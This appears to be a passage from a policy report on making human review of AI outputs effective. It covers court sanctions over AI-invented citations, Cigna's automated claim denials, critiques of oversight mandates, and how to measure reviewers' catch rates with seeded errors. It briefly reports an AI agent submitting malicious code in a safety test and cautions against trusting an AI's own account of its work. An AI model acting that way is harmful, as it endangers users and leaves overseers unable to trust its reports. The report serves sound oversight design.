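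The lawyer submitted further false citations after the court asked him to explain the first ones. The judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a full hearing of its case. She later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Three lawyers in Delaware handled a brief that cited invented authorities. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received it at the last minute but took responsibility for the errors. A magistrate judge found that all three had broken professional rules but imposed a $3,000 sanction only on the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

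A made-up case is much easier to spot than the misuse of a real one, because a reviewer only has to look it up. The trademark lawyer's mistakes got through because he never looked the cases up. Sullivan & Cromwell had a second check, so someone may have looked and still missed the errors, but whether that happened is unclear from the firm's public explanation.

### Why cases do not give rates

Above the Law reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin has catalogued more than a thousand court cases involving AI hallucinations. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without also knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

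The catalogue also contains only errors that someone noticed. Opponents can easily prove that a case does not exist, but may never notice that a real case offers weaker support than the brief claims. Invented citations may therefore be over-represented among known failures. Outsiders may not know whether an insurer used an algorithm at all. Bloomberg Government reports that some companies have denied using one on the claims in dispute, and that patients can find it hard to prove otherwise.

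Successful reviews usually leave less evidence than failed ones. If a lawyer deletes a false citation before filing, for example, reporters are unlikely to hear about it. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human maintainer rejected malicious code that an AI agent had submitted, but one case cannot show how often reviewers stop dangerous outputs.

Individual cases can still disprove general claims and help identify what to measure. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion shows that mandatory training and a second check are not always enough to keep false citations out of court. Cigna's scorecards are a reason to compare the number of cases a reviewer receives with the time a proper review takes.

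### The moral crumple zone

When a review fails, people may blame the reviewer for a problem that someone else created. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a situation in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over the system. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

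One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. Early accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the panel's design had helped cause them.

Cigna's doctors were in a position where this could happen. Their names appeared on the denial letters, but they had not written the list, and the company measured how many cases they got through. So far, though, the patients have sued only Cigna. The trademark lawyer fits Elish's idea poorly because he had the time and authority to check his brief and chose not to. The Delaware lawyer fits it better because he got the brief late, but the judge spared him the financial sanction. These examples suggest that a reviewer's share of the blame should depend on what they could have seen and done.

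### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviews 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

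Green argues that these policies depend on people judging an algorithm's advice well and correcting its mistakes, which they mostly cannot do. The policies also do harm, because a government can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it, and the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to that person when the system fails.

The experiments and records support much but not all of the first claim, because Allegheny's call workers, who had separate evidence, did not simply follow faulty scores.

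The second claim is harder to test, because nobody can observe whether an agency would have abandoned a system if it could not have promised human review. The Cigna case offers some support, although Cigna is a private company. A former executive told ProPublica that colleagues worried the system might fall into a "legal gray zone", but the legal department approved it. A doctor's signature may have made the system look lawful while adding almost no checking.

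Yet the same legal requirement gave Cigna's critics a basis for challenging its reviews. California's rules require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and the state's former insurance commissioner thought the reported review times warranted an inquiry. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who merely approved the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. If the law had allowed fully automatic denials, a 1.2-second review would not have violated any rule about reviewing claims.

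Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency instead of the reviewer. It would also take time, which could delay a system that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist.

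Defenders of human review can also reply that it serves due process as well as catching errors. Due process gives people a chance to answer the case against them, hear the reasons for a decision, and speak to someone with the power to change it. A referee who listens to a claimant can provide all three even if the referee's rulings are no more accurate than the AI's drafts.

But a signature alone does not provide it, as Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, found when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and ruled the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

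The outside review worked because the outside doctor had the evidence and the authority to reverse the decision. However, Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PXDX denial, so the first doctor's review would be the only one for the rest.

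## How to design and test a review step

An organisation can give its own reviewers the evidence and authority that the outside doctor had in the Cigna case, but it still has to measure whether they catch errors.

The table lists seven decisions in the order an organisation would face them, with the best available support for each recommendation. Field evidence comes from people doing their real jobs, and laboratory evidence comes from people doing set tasks. "Argument" means the recommendation is plausible but this report cites no direct test of it.

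| Decision | Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Can a person detect the errors? | Try reviewers on known errors first | Laboratory |
| Which outputs should they review? | Give risky outputs more time | Field, mainly one large trial |
| | Check a random sample of the rest | Argument |
| What evidence should they see? | Put source material beside each finding | Field, but observational |
| Should they answer before seeing the AI's output? | Only on points they can confirm themselves | Laboratory, with mixed results |
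| How much time should they have? | Set it from measured catch rates | Argument |
| What authority should they have? | Let them reject outputs without permission or penalty | Field, from case reports |
| What happens after a rejection? | Have someone else make the correction | Laboratory, but indirect |
| | Look for the same fault in other outputs | Argument |

### Whether a person can detect the errors

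An agency can begin by listing the errors that would do the most harm and asking what would reveal each one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides this question into whether the relevant information is available, whether the reviewer notices it and whether they interpret it correctly. Supplying the transcript lets a referee notice missing testimony, but it does not help if the draft cites a repealed law and the referee has not heard of the repeal.

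A trial on closed cases can show which errors referees are unable to catch even under good conditions. The agency gives them a mixture of correct drafts and drafts that specialists know to be wrong, along with the full file and as much time as they want. If they still miss most errors of one kind, a five-minute review will not catch them either. This could happen, since the freelancers who researched each of GPT-4's answers for about 20 minutes were no more accurate than someone who accepted them all. If referees catch an error in the trial but miss it at work, the cause is more likely to be lack of time, the review screen or pressure to approve, all of which the agency can change.

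Training may help reviewers catch some errors they would otherwise miss. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures. The paper cites research on diagnostic aids in process control, which found that experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias.

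### Which outputs to review

Suppose Nevada's system drafts 500 rulings a day, 25 of them wrong, and referees have 500 minutes to review them. If they spend one minute on each draft and catch 35 per cent of the errors, they catch about nine a day. The agency could instead use *routing*, which means choosing which drafts a person reviews. It might send referees only the 100 riskiest drafts and allow five minutes for each. If those drafts contain 70 per cent of the errors, and referees catch 75 per cent of the errors they see, they would catch 52.5 per cent of all errors (0.70 × 0.75), or about 13 a day, in the same 500 minutes.

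The gain disappears if the agency picks the wrong drafts:

| Share of all errors in the reviewed fifth | Overall catch rate | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 52.5% | 13.1 |
| 47% | 35% | 8.8 |
| 40% | 30% | 7.5 |
| 20% (no better than chance) | 15% | 3.8 |

In this example, routing is worthwhile only if the reviewed fifth contains more than about 47 per cent of the errors. Routing also keeps referees from introducing errors into drafts they don't review. If they wrongly change 2 per cent of the correct drafts they review, good routing leaves about 14 wrong rulings a day, while spending a minute on every draft leaves almost 26, slightly more than no review at all.

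The best field evidence for routing is the Swedish mammography trial. A radiologist still read every mammogram, however, so it supports giving low-risk cases less attention but not leaving them unreviewed.

#### Choosing the risky outputs

The AI's own confidence score can be an unreliable way to choose which answers a person should review. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tested eight versions of the set-up, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. All eight were between 68 and 70 per cent accurate when judged against human coders' labels. But when Yorke flagged every answer with a score below 0.99 for human review, the share flagged was 0.9 per cent in one version and 41 per cent in another. In some versions, the score may have come from a point in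 the text before the model gave its answer. An agency that copied another office's threshold could therefore send its reviewers far too many answers or almost none.

Sending reviewers the cases on which several versions disagree has a different weakness, because it misses the errors that all the versions share. In Yorke's experiment, all eight versions agreed on a label for 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different one. Those shared errors make up about half of the main version's errors. A rule that flagged only the disputed quarter of the questions would have shown reviewers the other half of those errors, which is close to the break-even point in the Nevada example. Yorke did not test how well people would have reviewed the flagged answers.

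Risk also depends on how much harm an error would do. A draft that would end a family's income deserves more review time than one that would delay a small payment, even if the AI is equally likely to get both wrong.

#### Checking what nobody reviewed

Without some check on the other 400 drafts, the agency would not know which row of the table applied to it. Referees would keep finding errors in the flagged drafts and could easily conclude that the routing worked.

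The agency could detect the problem by checking a random sample of the unflagged drafts. Checking ten a day for five minutes each would take a tenth of the reviewers' time. To make room, the agency could drop the ten least risky flagged drafts each day, which would lower the overall catch rate by about 5 percentage points at most. After 60 working days, the sample would include about 11 wrong drafts if the routing was good and about 30 if it was no better than chance. Reviewers who caught 75 per cent of them would find about 8 or 23, which is still a clear difference. The agency must choose the drafts at random, because it cannot use a sample of suspicious-looking ones to estimate how many errors the others contain.

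The EDPS accepts sampling where there are too many decisions to review, but warns that it leaves everyone outside the sample unprotected. It recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Routing can also change a decision's legal status. Under draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), a decision is solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in it, and occasional spot checks are not enough. A British agency that used this routing would therefore make 400 solely automated benefit decisions a day. UK law allows such decisions subject to restrictions and safeguards, but the agency could not describe them as human-reviewed. Reviewing all 500 cases for one minute each might not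 count as meaningful involvement either, because the reviewer has to take the relevant facts into account.

### What the reviewer sees, and when

Reviewers need facts that do not come from the AI, like the family records that seem to have helped Allegheny's call workers deal with faulty scores. An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong antidepressant recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate.

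Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that a system show the exact passages it used, separate evidence from inference and display conflicting sources. A referee would then see a witness's words beside each finding, along with any testimony against it. Kasneci and Kasneci argue for these features but did not test them.

They also suggest a box where reviewers justify their decision in their own words. Requiring this only for rejections will probably discourage reviewers from rejecting outputs, as requiring typed corrections did in the emissions experiment. The agency could instead ask for reasons in randomly chosen cases, whichever way the referee decides.

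Answering before seeing the AI's output helped people judge photographs of meals but not heart sounds, so it may work best on points that reviewers can confirm themselves. Referees could record the important dates and each witness's main claim before they see the draft. Writing the whole ruling first takes much longer, so the agency might require it only for a small random sample of appeals.

### Time, authority and rejected outputs

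The Nevada example assumes that reviewers catch 75 per cent of errors when they have five minutes per draft. A real agency would have to measure this, for example by giving reviewers drafts with known errors and randomly allowing two, five or ten minutes for each. It could then see whether reviewers catch enough additional errors in the extra minutes to justify the cost of their time.

Session length may matter too. The EU limits airport staff to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which the detection rate of airport screeners with a high workload fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes and then declined faster. Reading a ruling is a different task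 from inspecting X-ray images, so an agency should compare catch rates early and late in its own sessions before adopting the 20-minute limit.

Reviewers need enough time, training and management support to use their authority to override an output. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to decide how much help each jobseeker should get. Advisers could formally override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they processed. These cases show how an organisation can undermine its own review step, but they do not show how many more errors reviewers would have caught under better management.

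The EDPS also describes research with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were generally no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving such reviewers more power would not make the decisions fairer unless the company also changed what it expected of them.

Requiring a supervisor's approval or an extra form for only one choice can make that choice harder than the other. An agency may want this if one kind of mistake is much worse. For example, a child-welfare worker may need permission to close a high-risk report. If neither kind of mistake is much worse, the agency should make it about equally easy to accept or reject the AI's output.

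When a referee rejects a draft, the case still needs a correct ruling. Having a colleague write it spares the referee extra work that could discourage rejections, and lets the colleague decide the case without seeing the failed draft. If the AI rewrites the draft, a referee should review all of it again, because the new version may contain new mistakes. The agency also needs a rule for the claimant's payments until the case is decided, since a delay can do as much harm as a wrong ruling.

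A rejection may also reveal a fault that affects other cases. If three referees find the same repealed law cited in one week, the agency should search earlier rulings for it and correct the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes this systemic oversight from the review of individual outputs and suggests that different people may be responsible for each.

### What airports learned from planted threats

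Seeding real work with known errors is the most direct way to measure a catch rate. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fictional. The screener then inspects the bag again without the added image. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion by the researcher Broadbent of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

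Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images that software had shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The images appeared in 2.9 per cent of bags.

Buser and colleagues measured how far luck affected the scores by splitting each screener's results into two halves and comparing them. They express the result as *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training. Reaching 0.8 required between 159 and 324 images per screener in a half-year. The number needed rose over the four years because screeners detected more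 of the images, which left smaller differences between their scores. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to replace easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90 per cent.

Screeners with higher projection scores also detected more real objects in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security in their bags. However, the average detection rate in these tests was 79 per cent, lower than for the projected images. The projected images may be easier to detect, and screeners in an earlier study thought that about a third of such images looked unrealistic. An agency should therefore use seeded errors mainly to compare screens, teams or months, because the measured catch rate may overstate the real one.

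The airport study had no comparison group without planted threats, so it does not show that they make screeners more alert. It also lacked usable data on false alarms, so a screener who reported a threat in every bag would have had a perfect score.

### How many seeds an agency needs

If n is the number of seeds and h the catch rate, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n). At a catch rate of 60 per cent, the margins are:

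| Seeded errors | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

With 30 seeded errors, an agency could hardly tell a team that catches half of errors from one that catches three-quarters. Even if a team catches all 30, its true miss rate could still be near 10 per cent, because a team with that miss rate has about a 4 per cent chance of a perfect result.

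Comparing two versions of the screen takes more seeds. The agency would need about 360 for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 70 per cent. These figures treat every seed as an independent observation. If a few referees review most of the seeds, the formula understates the uncertainty in the results.

The agency also needs enough seeds for each type of error. If it divides 100 seeds equally among five types, the margin for each is about 21 points. It would do better to concentrate on the two or three types that would do the most harm.

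In the routing example, adding two seeds a day to the 100 reviewed drafts would produce 100 seeds in ten weeks. If five referees shared the work, each would take about a year to see 100. The agency could soon judge the review step as a whole, but it should not rank or punish individual referees after a few weeks.

### Realistic seeds that never reach a claimant

The seeds should resemble the mistakes the AI makes, because catch rates differ widely between types of error. An agency that seeded only wrong dates could report a high catch rate while its referees missed most legal errors. The random sample of unflagged drafts and rulings overturned by a higher authority are both good sources of realistic seeds, although the overturned rulings reveal only errors that someone noticed and appealed. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends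 a large library of items that represent the threats screeners must detect.

An agency can test referees by altering the draft in a live appeal or by inserting a complete closed case with the names changed. Altering a live draft takes less work and looks natural, but if the referee approves it and the software fails to remove the error, a real person receives a wrong ruling. With a closed case, nobody is waiting for the result. Specialists can check the whole file beforehand, and the agency can include correct drafts to measure how often referees wrongly override them.

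Whichever method it uses, the agency should keep a list of seeds that reviewers cannot see and block every draft on it from release. It should also count the seeds added and removed each day, and stop releasing rulings if the counts do not match. If it altered a live draft to make a seed, a referee must review the original after the test, as airport screeners recheck the bag after theirs.

Seeds measure the catch rate but not the false override rate. To estimate the false override rate, specialists can examine the drafts that referees changed in normal work. Suppose referees changed 60 of 1,000 drafts, and the specialists find that 28 of those changes made a correct ruling wrong. If about 950 of the drafts were originally correct, the false override rate is about 3 per cent. The specialists should not know which version came from the AI, in case they favour their colleagues or distrust the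 machine.

Seeding also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert. If the AI gets 1 per cent of drafts wrong and the agency plants errors in another 2 per cent, reviewers encounter three times as many drafts with errors. If this makes them more alert, the measured catch rate applies only while the seeding continues. The agency should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not in which drafts, and should tell them afterwards what they missed.

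### Comparing the official and scholarly advice

Regulators and researchers give overlapping advice for different purposes. The EDPS advises organisations on how to make oversight effective but does not interpret the law. The ICO's draft guidance defines when human involvement is meaningful under UK law, and the consultation on it closed in May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*, 2026). *Keeping an Eye on AI* provides a template for planning and documenting oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) focuses on agents that carry out many steps on their own.

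| Source | Main advice | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EDPS | Give reviewers time, authority and training; audit them; consider a second reviewer and simulated errors | Trials showing how much these measures help people who review AI outputs |
| ICO | The reviewer must be competent, consider the relevant facts and be able to change the decision before it takes effect | A catch rate or other measure of success in its criteria |
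| *Keeping an Eye on AI* | Document who monitors what, how they decide and how they can intervene | Evidence that using the template reduces errors |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Save people's attention for decisions that need judgment, and plant errors to test it | A trial of the proposed measures |

All four call for reviewers to have relevant information and real power to intervene. They differ most on how to find out whether the review works. In its draft, the ICO asks organisations to record how a person took part in each decision. As with the nurses' double checks, such a record shows little about the quality of the review.

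In earlier advice, the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The EDPS notes that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95 per cent of cases. High agreement can have more than one explanation, so an organisation should follow it up by testing reviewers with seeded errors.

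The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* notes that a hiring manager may carefully weigh a successful candidate's answers but reject another candidate with one click because of a low score. Organisations should therefore test approvals and refusals separately. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The EDPS claims that threat image projection prevents complacency, which is a stronger claim than the airport data support. It is also more confident about having two people review a decision than the hospital evidence justifies, especially if the second person sees the first person's answer. However, the EDPS says evidence should guide the design of oversight, and it calls for standard measures of how well oversight works.

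*Keeping an Eye on AI* tries its template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Finding such a gap on paper is useful and takes little effort, but the exercise only tested whether people could use the template, so it doesn't show whether they made fewer mistakes afterwards.

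Mitchell and colleagues offer the most detailed ideas for reviewing agents' actions. Users could review related actions as a group instead of approving each one, and the agent would need explicit permission before a consequential step. An organisation could watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or treat missed seeded errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to game the measures.

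Their central claim is that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The colonoscopy studies give only mixed evidence for this. Regular practice without AI still seems a sensible precaution, and it lets the agency measure how well its staff decide on their own.

### When to use something other than review

A program should do any check that does not require judgment. It can look up whether a cited case exists, compare dates with the file and add up payments. In the legal cases with false citations, an automatic search of a reliable database could have found every invented case. The program should not rely on the AI's own account of its work. The agency should test the program with planted errors too.

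If mistakes are easy to undo, an organisation can let the AI act first and have people correct its errors afterwards. For example, a coding agent can work on a copy of the files so that the developer can discard its changes. A benefits agency might let the system approve straightforward claims but require a person to decide refusals. Automatic approvals would still need care, because recovering an overpayment from someone who has already spent it can cause hardship. A reversible action is also safe only if someone notices the mistake in time to undo it.

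Limiting what the AI is used for is better when reviewers can handle some cases but not others. If referees reliably catch errors in appeals about missed deadlines but not in disputes about why someone lost their job, the agency can restrict the AI to deadline appeals. Kasneci and Kasneci propose automating low-risk actions, requiring human confirmation for medium-risk ones and independent verification for high-risk ones. Mitchell and colleagues would also set firm limits on what an agent may do without approval. Neither proposal is backed by trial evidence, but a limit on an agent's permissions works even when nobody is paying attention.

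An agency should consider releasing an AI's outputs without review and auditing a random sample if the law allows it and a trial on the agency's own cases shows that the AI makes fewer errors alone than with a reviewer. People would still need a way to appeal to someone with the evidence and authority to change the result.

Human review cannot make some systems acceptable. The EDPS would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright, because a reviewer cannot correct a method that is unsound or violates people's rights. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that overseeing groups of interacting agents in real time may be infeasible. An organisation should not deploy a system if its errors could do serious, irreversible harm and neither people nor automated checks can reliably catch them, unless it has good evidence that the system does less harm than the process it would replace.
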